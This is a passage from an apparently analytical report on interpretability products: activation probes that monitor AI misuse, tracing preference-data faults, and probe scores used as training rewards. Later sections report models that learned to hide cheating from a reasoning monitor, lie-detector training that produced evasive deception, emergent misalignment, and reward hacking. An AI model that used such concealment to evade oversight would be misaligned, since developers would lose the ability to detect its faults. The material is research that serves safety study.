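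On balance, most companies should start with raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is worth trying if the labelled data are artificial or scarce and somebody has already trained one for the model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI seem to prefer raw activations too. A late 2026 study by the AI developer Reflection AI compares published probe designs from all three, and none of them uses a sparse autoencoder.

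Features could also make it easier to check what a probe has learned. If a filter for phone numbers relied on a feature for any long number, an engineer could see the mistake before customers complained about missing order numbers. Goodfire says the features in Rakuten's filter are easy to interpret but has not published the evidence.

### Running probes in live services

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a study from Reflection AI, tested a probe on AI agents, which may work for hours and call other programs. The aim was to find the harmful part of a long session, not just flag the whole session. The probe updates a small memory at every token, so its score can rise when a user makes a harmful request and fall when the model refuses. It has about 350,000 parameters, while Beam, the model it monitors, has about 500 billion.

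The researchers divided each session into chunks, such as a single request or action, and compared the probe with three LLM judges. The best judge was Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. They chose every threshold so that at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set triggered an alarm.

| | Probe | Kimi K3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
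| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe caught many more harmful chunks than the judge, partly because it raised more alarms overall. The two were nearly level at detecting harmful sessions, but under a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, the probe caught 80% of them and the judge caught 65%. The probe's ability to locate harm within a session would help an operator who wants to interrupt an agent in the middle of a harmful action. An operator who only wants a list of suspicious accounts would gain less accuracy but would still save the cost of the judge.

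The judges did better than the probe on ordinary coding sessions. The probe flagged 0.56% of these and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, though Kimi K3 scored each session as a whole and had its own threshold. At a million such sessions a day, the probe would raise about 5,600 false alarms and Kimi K3 about 300. All three judges also did better than the probe on single requests when false alarms had to be rare.

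In one respect, the comparison favours the probe, which Alfano and colleagues trained on more than a million labelled chunks, while the judges were general models with a prompt. A fairer comparison would have included a small text classifier trained on the same chunks, similar to the DeBERTa model in Goodfire's test. The labels came from an LLM judge that could make many calls for each chunk, which would be far too expensive on live traffic. The probe is in effect a cheaper approximation of that judge. Its accuracy was still improving at a million chunks, so a developer may save money on running the monitor only after spending a good deal on labels.

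Running the probe also adds a small cost. The figure of 10,000 times cheaper compares a probe with a judge, and leaves out most of the work of extracting activations from a busy system and holding back each word until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured this overhead on a server with four graphics chips and 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared the chips with the model, the server produced 4.8% less text, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but increased the number of chips by a quarter. Sharing is cheaper unless one extra chip can serve several such servers.

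Until recently each company had to write its own code to connect probes to the server that runs the model. Goodfire described cyber monitors for Kimi K3 in October 2026 but did not release its code for this. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for connecting their probe to vLLM and SGLang, two popular free programs for running language models. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) provides a free tool that lets an engineer specify in a short text file which activations a probe should receive. The engineer can make generation wait for the probe, which can then stop a reply, or let the probe run alongside and only record its scores. Khatri has measured the tool's speed only on a laptop running GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Eight small probes added about 1.3 milliseconds per token, or 2.7%, and the percentage would be higher on fast hardware.

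Many models come with a small extra module that speeds up text generation by guessing the next few tokens, which the main model then checks. Zhang and colleagues gave this module a short learned input and trained a classifier on its output. On a test of whether a user's request contradicted the operator's instructions, the classifier scored 90% with a medium-sized open model, compared with 93% for MultiMax and 80% for GPT-5.4 mini as a judge.

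Free tools help people who use probes but make it harder to charge for probes, as the sellers of credit explanations found when LIME and SHAP were free. Good labelled data is still scarce, as is testing on each customer's traffic, which looks more like consultancy than software. Determined attackers still get past both probes and LLM judges, so probes also need to be part of a larger defence.

Most of these products protect a model from its users, so they do little to reveal what the model may be hiding. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would work on a model that was trying to evade it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) comes closer to addressing this problem, with probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score on a task. (Developers can also use a probe's score as a reward in training, which has its own risks.) Researchers can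 often confirm this kind of cheating by checking the model's work, so they can collect labelled examples of it, which they still lack for hidden aims. If somebody found a way to train a probe for hidden aims, a developer that already runs misuse probes could deploy it cheaply on its existing infrastructure.

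## Finding faults in training data by reading the model's internals

Google's misuse probes read the activations of a finished model, but activations can also help a developer predict, before training, what the data will teach a model. This is hard to predict from preference data, in which each record has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. The model learns whatever separates the better answers from the worse ones, so if the better answers also happen to contain more flattery or bold text, the trained model will produce more of both. The developer usually finds out from tests or complaints after training, and then has to guess which of several hundred thousand pairs were responsible.

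A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training and adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, p₀ is the frozen copy's probability for the same answer, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the copy. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The formula doesn't include the reason somebody preferred the chosen answer, so training rewards both the good advice and the bold text around it.

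### Predicting what a data set will teach

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, from June 2026, describes a way to look for such accidents before training. The full method is in a paper by the company's researchers, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues' *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). They tested it mainly on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for its Olmo models. The procedure is:

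1. Take the model as it is just before DPO and train a sparse autoencoder on its activations. The main experiment used a version of Llama 3.1 8B and a dictionary of about 65,000 features.
2. Run every prompt and both of its answers through the model, and record which features are active.
3. Group features that tend to be active together, so that a concept such as refusal isn't scattered over many narrow features. This gave 814 groups.
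4. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer. This gave 512 groups, typically of about 400 pairs.
5. For each combination of a feature group and a group of pairs, measure how much more often the features appear in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. Subtract the same figure for the rest of the data.
6. Repeat the measurement on two halves of the data and drop any result that changes direction.
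7. Read examples from the highest-ranked combinations, then remove or relabel the pairs that teach something unwanted, or change the training to counteract them.

Suppose that ten features represent refusal, and that one group of pairs consists of requests for help with crimes, presented as fiction. The table shows how many of the ten features appear in each answer. (A feature counts if it is active on more than 1% of the answer's tokens.)

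| Pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Difference, divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | −0.4 |

The average is −0.4. Suppose it is +0.1 in the rest of the data, perhaps because the chosen answers are longer and more features appear in them. Subtracting that gives a result of −0.5 for this group, so DPO should make the model refuse such requests less often. The result is −0.4 for pairs 1 and 3 alone and −0.6 for pairs 2 and 4. Both are negative, so the result passes the check in step 6.

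That check is weak on its own, because two halves of pure noise agree in direction half the time. There are also more than 400,000 combinations to check, from 814 groups of features and 512 groups of pairs. Bhalla and colleagues therefore rank the differences that pass according to the smaller of the two half-results, so that differences that are large in both halves come first. Goodfire has put the Dolci results online in a viewer, and warns in the notes that the significance scores are inflated and useful only for ranking.

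A second version of the method groups the features that appear in prompts, finds the prompts where each group is most active, and measures how the chosen and rejected answers to those prompts differ. It is better for finding behaviors that appear only in one context, such as flattering people who ask about physics.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci, sampled its answers before and after training, and measured how much each group of features had changed. The first version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9). The prompt-based version had an R² of 0.58, which is unsurprising because its groups often cover only about 0.1% of the data.

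An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but there are two reasons for caution. First, DPO pushes a model towards the chosen answers, so any good description of how they differ from the rejected ones might predict the result well. The paper gives no comparable score for a simpler description, such as word counts. Second, the researchers used the same dictionary to make the predictions and to measure the outcome. The dictionary accounts for 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci, so both the predictions and the measurements would miss a change in the remaining 17%.

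### What Dolci taught the models

The most serious prediction was that Dolci would weaken the model's refusals. Some of its pairs present a harmful request as fiction, and the chosen answer plays along while the rejected one refuses. One such pair asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer in a lawless world. The model had refused a request about illegally modifying a handgun, supposedly for a thriller, but it complied after DPO.

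Bhalla and colleagues tried to repair this on four models. The largest used a different preference data set from Ai2. One repair removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. Another kept all the pairs but added a refusal term to the loss. The table shows how often each model gave harmful responses in safety tests.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs removed | DPO with added term |
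|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Removing pairs undid the damage in all four models, and their accuracy on general tests stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. The added term reduced harmful responses further but made the models more cautious. The repaired Llama model answered only 84% of harmless requests in one test, compared with 99% after ordinary DPO. For the smaller models, these figures come from the best of several settings, so a customer can expect somewhat worse results.

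To make the repairs, the researchers scored the pairs using a single direction for refusal, computed as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They used the feature dictionary only to identify the problem, which ordinary safety tests also show once the model has been trained.

It is more useful for habits that nobody would test for. Dolci turned out to contain a cluster of requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The chosen answers oblige in vivid detail and the rejected ones decline. The prompt-based version of the method also found pairs that reward answers full of web links, praise for muddled physics questions, and familiarity with the data sets used to test AI. Bhalla and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each of these habits and tried to train them away in Llama 3.1 8B:

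| Habit | Before DPO | After DPO | Best repair | What the repair used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 | Text search for links |
| Praise for nonsense physics (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | Added term in the loss |
| Features of the pond stories (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | Keyword search |
| Recognising a test from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% | Added term in the loss |

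DPO made all four habits worse, as predicted, but the repairs mostly failed. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it reversed about 15% of the increase. That repair used an ordinary text search, not the model's internals, to choose which 3.75% of the pairs to remove. Goodfire says it could not fully remove the links or the flattery, and calls better repairs for such narrow habits one of its most urgent aims.

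Two of the failures cast some doubt on how well the method traces a habit to its source. When the researchers removed the flagged cluster for the pond stories and for the recognition of tests, then retrained the model, both habits were slightly stronger than with no repair. With 100 prompts the increase could easily be noise, but both habits should have weakened clearly if the flagged pairs had been the main cause. Bhalla and colleagues later found a much larger cluster of similar stories in Ai2's examples for the training stage before DPO. A developer who checks only the preference data can therefore find a real fault and still miss most of its cause.

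Goodfire also planted a fault by rewriting about 5% of the training examples, in both DPO and the stage before it, so that the answers brought up goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers to unrelated test questions. All four repairs the researchers tried greatly reduced these mentions.

Goodfire says the experiment shows that it can find and fix a known fault. The evidence is much better for fixing than for finding. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers built the direction for goblins from examples written to contain goblins, so they already knew what to look for. Searching the data for the word "goblin" would also have found the fault. Planted faults can also be a poor guide to natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily researchers could detect a planted behaviour depended on the training method and on how they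 had generated the training data.

### Tracing a known fault to its examples

Often a developer already knows what is wrong with a model and wants to find the preference pairs that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, earlier in 2026) addresses this simpler problem by studying a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an older Ai2 model. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

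The method needs no feature dictionary. Let *a* be the average activations of the model from before DPO as it reads an answer. Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that showed the fault and averaged the difference between the new answer and the old one:

b = average of [ a(answer after DPO) − a(answer before DPO) ]

They computed a similar difference for every pair in the training data, then measured how closely the two point in the same direction:

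d = a(chosen) − a(rejected)

score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

A score near 1 means a pair pushes the model towards the fault, and a score near −1 means it pushes the model away. In most of the highest-scoring pairs, at about 0.6, the request was crude or sexual, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused.

Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 and repeated the training, which cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, cut harmful responses by 78% but slightly lowered the model's score in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the data set. Leaving out everything from the four worst was simpler and worked best, cutting harmful responses by 84% with no loss in mathematics. A developer would probably never have thought of this without a score for every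 pair, although another scoring method might have identified the same four models.

This study compared the probe with two other methods. One was an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, which rated how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The other was gradient-based attribution, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each training example pushed it towards a given behaviour. The probe reduced the fault most when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but both other methods did better than the probe at the smallest number of removed pairs tested.

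Scoring the whole data set cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. Goodfire sums this up as a tenth of the cost "once the probe is trained", which leaves out the cost of building the probe. To find suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the formatting instruction, from two versions of the model. GPT-5 mini rated all 3.2 million answers. Rating the 756,000 answers in the training data cost $500, so at the same price per answer, building the probe would have cost about $2,100. A developer could surely manage with fewer samples. Either way, the work is cheap for a company that trains models, so the cost matters less than which method finds the right pairs.

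Researchers are also combining the approaches. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traces a behaviour to training examples starting from a probe or autoencoder feature that represents it, whereas earlier methods started from individual test answers.

### OpenAI's work on misaligned answers

OpenAI has used feature dictionaries to study emergent misalignment, an effect of training data that researchers discovered in 2025. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, may start to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for instance by fantasising about world domination. A developer who checked that code for hostile remarks would not find any.

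OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) recount in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the researchers first compared the model before and after the harmful training and picked out the features whose activity had changed most. One that had become more active seemed to represent a "misaligned persona". OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes several features, from a dictionary of 2 million, that were related to a helpful assistant and became less active after training on bad advice. In both cases, the researchers report that the features helped cause the change in behaviour.

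Outside researchers have since trained dictionaries for open Llama and Qwen models to look for similar features, and have released the dictionaries for others to check (*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, 2025).

This work is closer to the safety-critical goals of interpretability than anything Goodfire found in Dolci, because it concerns a broad change in a model's character that isn't explicit in the training data. A developer could watch the persona feature during training and stop if it became more active. But the models' misbehaviour was easy to see in their answers, so these experiments don't show that the feature would reveal a model that was hiding its aims. Developers can also repair an affected model without knowing anything about its features, by training it further on a few hundred harmless examples.

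### Whether simpler methods would do as well

Text search costs almost nothing and gave the best result for both invented links and pond stories. It might also do well on refusals, since they tend to begin with stock phrases like "I'm sorry, but I can't". The rejected answer is a refusal in each of the five highest-scoring pairs in the OLMo 2 study, but neither study reports the result of searching for those phrases. Text search works only if somebody knows what to look for.

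Embeddings can find groups of texts that nobody thought to look for. An embedding turns a whole text into one list of numbers, and texts with similar lists usually have similar subjects. Goodfire objects that an embedding mixes every aspect of a text together, while features separate the subject from the tone or the formatting. This is plausible, and an experiment on formatting gives it some support. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning one habit, such as using emojis, most tools also suppressed other habits, such as bold text and tables. Tools based on autoencoder features suppressed other habits less, but they were also less effective against the targeted habit.

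The strongest alternative to Goodfire's method is to have a language model read the data. Goodfire argues that such a reader "has to guess what will be learned", while its own method measures this directly. But the method measures how the chosen and rejected answers differ inside the model, and predicting what training will do with that difference takes a further step. A good reader can also describe how two answers differ. At the price Xiao and Aranguri paid, GPT-5 mini could read all of Dolci for about $340. Goodfire's researchers already use a language model to label their clusters, but they have not reported a comparison in which a language model searches for unknown faults without the features.

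A developer could also train the model once, sample its answers to the data set's prompts before and after training, and have a language model list the differences. Since the prompts include the pond stories, this might find them too. It requires a full training run, so it makes more sense for a small model than for a frontier one. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a related approach at OpenAI, in which reasoning models look for unknown faults in real conversations, helped by how the users respond. This approach doesn't require predicting a fault in advance, but some users will already have encountered the fault by the time it is found.

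The closest thing to an independent test predates Goodfire's method. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose comparison of probes found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders, also used autoencoders to look for errors in two data sets. One consisted of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to represent bad grammar was active on many sentences labelled as grammatical, and most of these sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. In a vote on a sample of 1,000 sentences, three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. In the other data set, which contained texts by people and by ChatGPT, a punctuation feature revealed that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about style.

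The researchers could have made both discoveries without an autoencoder. Logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, led them to the same errors when they applied it to the raw activations. The autoencoder's one clear advantage was on the sentences with wrong labels, where its single grammar feature classified the grammar considerably more accurately than logistic regression did, probably because a classifier trained on wrong labels learns some of the mistakes. This advantage might carry over to preference data, which contain many questionable labels, but neither data set in the study contained preference pairs. The study also did not try to predict the effects of training.

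Ai2 supplied the open data and intermediate models that made the Olmo experiments possible. Its article on the case describes Goodfire's results but doesn't report a replication, so it isn't an independent test either. So far, the evidence that predictive data debugging works comes from Goodfire, the company that sells it, though anyone can repeat the experiments on the same public data.

### Silico

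Goodfire sells these tools as part of Silico, a platform for people who train models. Its earlier product, Ember, was for people who used them. Silico came out in April 2026, and MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026) described it as a way to look inside a model and adjust it during training. According to Goodfire, Silico combines the company's interpretability methods with a shared workspace and an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. The company advertises it for all kinds of models, including biology models, and offers early access on request.

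*Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, gives Silico's price for business customers as $1,000 a month per user. It adds that Silico began as an internal tool, and that projects in which Goodfire's engineers work with a customer can easily cost seven figures. Goodfire's product page advertises the organisations it has worked with but doesn't say which use Silico, so it is hard to tell how well the software sells.

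Goodfire would need about 83 platform users paying for a full year to match the revenue from one $1 million project. The platform could still become the larger business, since it doesn't need a team of engineers for each customer. But a customer with its own model also needs a feature dictionary for that model and someone who can judge whether a flagged cluster matters. If the agent can't do that work reliably, many customers will still need Goodfire's engineers.

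## Using internal signals as a reward in training

Predictive data debugging changes what a model learns by changing its training data, but a developer can also build a probe into the training process. This approach suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning has worked best for mathematics and code, where scoring an answer costs almost nothing. Scoring a biography for accuracy takes a person or a language model with web search, and both are too slow and expensive for millions of attempts.

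In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, to correct or retract its own false claims. They used scores from probes as the reward.

### How a probe's score becomes a reward

Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't need a feature dictionary. It works like this:

1. Collect long factual answers. The researchers used Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma's answers contained about 65 checkable claims each.
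2. Label the claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, looked them up on the web and marked 23% as false.
3. Train two probes on Gemma's activations, one to find claims and one to flag those that are probably false.
4. Ask Gemma to stand by, correct or retract each false claim. Have Gemini grade the corrections and retractions, and train two more probes to predict the grades.
5. Start the reinforcement learning. Gemma writes new answers, the first two probes flag claims, and Gemma makes 32 attempts at dealing with each flagged claim. The other two probes score the attempts.

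Only 15% of Gemma's corrections in step 4 fixed the error. In step 5, the reward for a correction is the probe's estimate of how likely it is to be good, up to 0.95. The reward for a retraction is about two-thirds as large, because correcting an error is harder and more useful than withdrawing the claim. Vague attempts and standing by the claim get no reward, and unreadable attempts get a penalty of 0.2.

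The probes that set the reward read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text. If they read the activations of the model in training, that model could raise its reward by changing its activations without improving its corrections. With the frozen copy, it can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, though it could still learn to write bad corrections that score well.

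A probe can find errors in Gemma's activations that Gemma still goes on to make. Goodfire's article on *Features as Rewards* suggests this may be because earlier training rewarded fluent, confident answers over accurate ones, or because the part of the model that checks a fact has little influence on the part that writes it down.

### How much the training helped

The number of false claims fell by 58%, from about 17.5 per answer to 7.4. This is the result for the whole system, in which the probes keep running after training and the model adds its corrections to the answer as it writes. The table shows how much each part contributes.

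| System | Fall in false claims |
|---|---|
| Trained model without the probes | 10% |
| Original model with the probes | 31% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded examples, with the probes | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning, with the probes | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 corrections | 58% |

A customer who ran the trained model like any other model would get only the 10%. Most of the rest comes from inserting corrections early, which makes what the model writes next more accurate. Reinforcement learning did clearly better than fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning result comes from a single run. None of these systems could look anything up, so a firm that can give its model web search should try that first.

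Prasad and colleagues checked whether the training had damaged the model. The trained model made as many claims as before, and Gemini rated its answers better than the original model's 50.9% of the time. On ten standard tests, the largest drop in score was two percentage points. But the original model scored only 23% on a mathematics test where Google reports 84%, perhaps because the testing software failed to recognise many correct answers. If so, the comparison would miss some kinds of damage.

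As a side effect of the training, the model almost never stood by a true claim that the probes wrongly flagged, whereas the original model did so 37% of the time. The reward encouraged this because standing by a claim earned nothing. Each answer therefore withdraws or "corrects" about one true statement. These errors are already counted in the 58% figure. In about 3% of answers, the inserted corrections derailed the text. When asked about a real US Supreme Court case, for example, the model retracted its claim that the case existed, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

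Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring an attempt with the probes costs about one ninetieth as much as scoring it with Gemini. The first 300 steps of training involved 9.8 million attempts. At $35 per thousand web searches, Gemini would have cost $344,064, while the probes cost $3,818. But these figures leave out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions for the two reward probes, which would cost about $23,000 at the same price. Including the labels, the probes cost about one thirteenth as much as Gemini, and that fraction would approach one ninetieth only if the developer reused the probes for many training runs. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that the model might have needed fewer attempts with Gemini's grades.

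Gemma could also grade its own corrections, which would avoid both Gemini's fees and the need for probes. But in an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own grades made it produce more false claims.

### Intentional design

Goodfire describes the hallucination work as an early example of "intentional design", a programme that its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. McGrath wants them to see what each example is about to teach the model and to choose which parts it learns.

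He gives the example of a text that solves arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire computes a score for each feature *i* in a dictionary:

aᵢ = (1/n) Σₜ fᵢ(t) · (dᵢ · gₜ)

Here fᵢ(t) is the feature's strength at token *t*, dᵢ is its direction, and gₜ is the gradient, which measures how the training loss would change if the activations at that token changed. The text would most affect the features with large scores, and the developer can read their labels to see which concern arithmetic and which concern pirates.

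If the developer deletes the pirate directions from the gradient, the model learns another way to represent them, because the training text still rewards pirate speech. McGrath's principle is therefore to avoid fighting gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights. He says other algorithms can select what a model learns, and names several published methods that Goodfire has drawn on. He also concedes that better data would solve the pirate problem. He imagines that, in the long run, a language model with a written constitution would monitor each training step and determine what should be learned.

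Goodfire's *Customer Stories* lists intentional model design as one of the company's two main lines of customer work. But that category includes probes that monitor a finished model, so the listing doesn't show that anyone has paid to use interpretability in training.

### The objection to training on a detector

Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on what they learn by inspecting how it got there. He cites a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, from 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The reasoning goes as follows:

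1. A developer has a detector for some fault and lowers the model's reward whenever the detector finds it.
2. The model can avoid the penalty by dropping the fault, or by keeping it in a form that the detector misses.
3. Training reinforces whatever avoids the penalty, so it can reinforce either.
4. In both cases the detector stops finding the fault, so the developer can no longer use it to tell whether the fault has gone.

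OpenAI saw something similar when it used one language model to check another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. Mowshowitz recounts that adding this monitor to the reward helped at first. With more training, the monitored model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

The objection matters most for hidden aims. If a detector of hidden aims stops working, a developer may have no other way to find them, whereas it can still look up false claims. Goodfire's plans revived the argument in February 2026, because frontier developers that bought such methods might undermine the tools that other researchers want to keep for a final test before release.

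Avoiding interpretability tools in training isn't completely safe either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for its outputs can also learn to write innocent-looking reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning as well.

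### Whether frozen detectors solve the problem

Goodfire's main reply is that the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained can't alter the activations the probe reads. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), a post from the LessWrong debate, helps to show the limits of this protection. Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models trained in the straightforward way, but defends a different, brain-like design in which the reward can't directly change the part of the system that the detector reads. He later added the correction that if the system happens to deceive in a way the detector misses, the reward will still teach it to do so again. The same applies to a frozen copy, because the model can still happen to produce text that fools the probe.

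*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) showed that this can happen. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B situations in which it could lie. In one, a company's finance chief asks an AI system about rumours of a problem, and the system's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie the detector caught −1, and a lie it missed 2. The detector read only the original model's activations, and the researchers used it only to label the training data beforehand, so the model in training couldn't interfere with it.

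Some lies are harder to detect than others, and a model that makes many attempts can find them. In some runs of reinforcement learning, over 85% of the final model's answers were deceptive. If every lie had the same chance *p* of being caught, even a mediocre detector should be enough, because lying would earn 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p points on average, which is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever *p* is above one third.

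Other runs produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough or when a strong penalty kept the model close to the original. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, fewer than 25% of answers were deceptive at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

In the lying experiment, the model gained something by lying, which is probably the most important difference from Goodfire's experiment. In Goodfire's training, a bad correction earned nothing extra unless it fooled the probe, so writing a good one may have been the easiest way to score higher. Commercial training is often more like the lying experiment. Users may prefer a confident answer to an honest one, and a programming task may reward any code that passes the tests.

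Even without such a temptation, a probe that accurately identifies correct answers can work badly as a reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a simple probe could identify the correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. They repeated the study with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was larger but still an eighth of the size of Goodfire's.

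The type of probe may also matter. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites a finding by Gupta and Jenner that models learned to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning, while attention probes and probes that take a maximum remained effective. Goodfire's reward probes were attention probes. The paper also cites Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced flattery by penalising a probe's score. These results suggest that training on a probe doesn't always teach evasion, but a developer can't assume that a frozen copy will prevent it.

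### Held-out detectors and harmless targets

McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability tools in training and another for the final test. The training tools must need little compute because they run constantly, while the final test can be slow and thorough because it runs once before release. He admits that the two sets may share assumptions about how models represent concepts, in which case a model that evades one may evade the other. The final test can also become less reliable over time. If a developer retrains the model every time it fails and releases the first version that passes, it is selecting for models that pass, whether or not they still have the fault.

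Another reply is that training on some signals is harmless. If training made a probe for factual errors unreliable, little would be lost, since a web search can also find those errors. But the probe may rely on some of the same activations as a lie detector, so the training could make the lie detector less reliable too. Before selling this kind of training to a frontier developer, a vendor could test whether lie detectors work as well on the model after training as they did before.

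### How to recognise learned concealment

A falling alarm rate can't show whether training removed a fault or hid it. For that, somebody has to count the faults without using the detector. Suppose a model tells 100 lies before training, and the detector catches 80. After training it tells 40:

| | Lies | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After, if the model is more honest | 40 | 24 | 16 |
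| After, if it has learned to conceal | 40 | 4 | 36 |

The share of lies caught falls in both cases, from 80% to 60% or 10%. Training may have removed the lies that were easiest to catch, so a moderate fall doesn't prove concealment. A rise in the number missed, from 20 to 36, is much stronger evidence, because it means the model is telling new lies that the detector misses. The researchers could then train a fresh probe on the new model. If it found the lies, the information would still be in the activations and only the old detector would have failed.

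In Goodfire's results, the probe that flags false claims passes this test. With Gemini's labels as the independent count, Goodfire found that the probes missed about 6.6 false claims per answer before training and 6.2 after, even when they read the trained model's own activations. But the training never rewarded the model for avoiding that probe, so it put little pressure on the model to evade it.

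The evidence on the two reward probes is less complete. Prasad and colleagues report that the probes choose corrections equally well whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. The model's activations therefore haven't changed in a way that makes the probes less accurate, but the text was the same in both cases, so the comparison can't show whether the model has learned to write text that fools them. Gemini's grades are more reassuring, because the share of flagged false claims that it judged properly corrected or retracted rose from 17% to 52%. Most of what the model learned therefore can't have been a way to fool the probes.

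After training, though, the probes were less useful for choosing between corrections. Using them to choose the best of 32 attempts had raised that share from 17% to 31% before training, but raised it only from 52% to 55% afterwards. The trained model's attempts may be more alike, or the remaining bad ones may be those the probes can't recognise. Training for much longer could help to settle this. If the probes' scores kept rising while Gemini's grades stalled or fell, the model would be learning to raise its probe scores without making better corrections. Prasad and colleagues think that more training might change their result.

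Researchers can't run the same check on a naturally occurring hidden aim, because they have no equivalent of a web search to count the cases the detector missed. They would instead have to plant an aim in a model, train against a detector for it, and see whether the aim survived.

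## Auditing models from the inside for their developers

Researchers also plant hidden behaviour in models to find out how well auditors can detect it. An auditor is a person or AI agent that looks for unwanted behaviour a developer's ordinary tests may have missed. Some auditors can only chat with the model, while others can also read and alter its activations and search its training data. A developer needs to know how much this extra access helps before paying for an internal audit.

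### How an internal audit works

Suppose a model secretly favours Russia when it discusses foreign policy. An internal audit might go as follows:

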